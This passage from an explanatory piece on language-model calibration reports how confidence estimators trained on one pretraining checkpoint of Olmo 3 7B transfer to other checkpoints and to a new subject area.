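Good performance on one checkpoint is also a poor guide to performance on another. For Olmo 3 7B, a confidence estimator trained on a checkpoint from 10% of the way through pretraining had an AUROC of 0.87 on the finished model, almost as high as one trained on the finished model itself (0.89). In the other direction, an estimator trained on the finished model reached only 0.67 on the early checkpoint. Wang and colleagues even trained an estimator that worked on one checkpoint and failed on the next. Many different ways of estimating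 confidence work equally well on a given model, and a test on that model can't show which of them will still work after more training.

Training on several checkpoints at once helped, probably because it favours signals that the checkpoints share. But these checkpoints all came from ordinary pretraining, so the experiments don't show how long the calibration from a method like RLCR would last if a customer then fine-tuned the model on, say, legal documents. When Wang and colleagues moved from trivia to biomedical questions, training on the later checkpoints lost most of its advantage, so a developer would need new labels for the new subject as well as for the new model.
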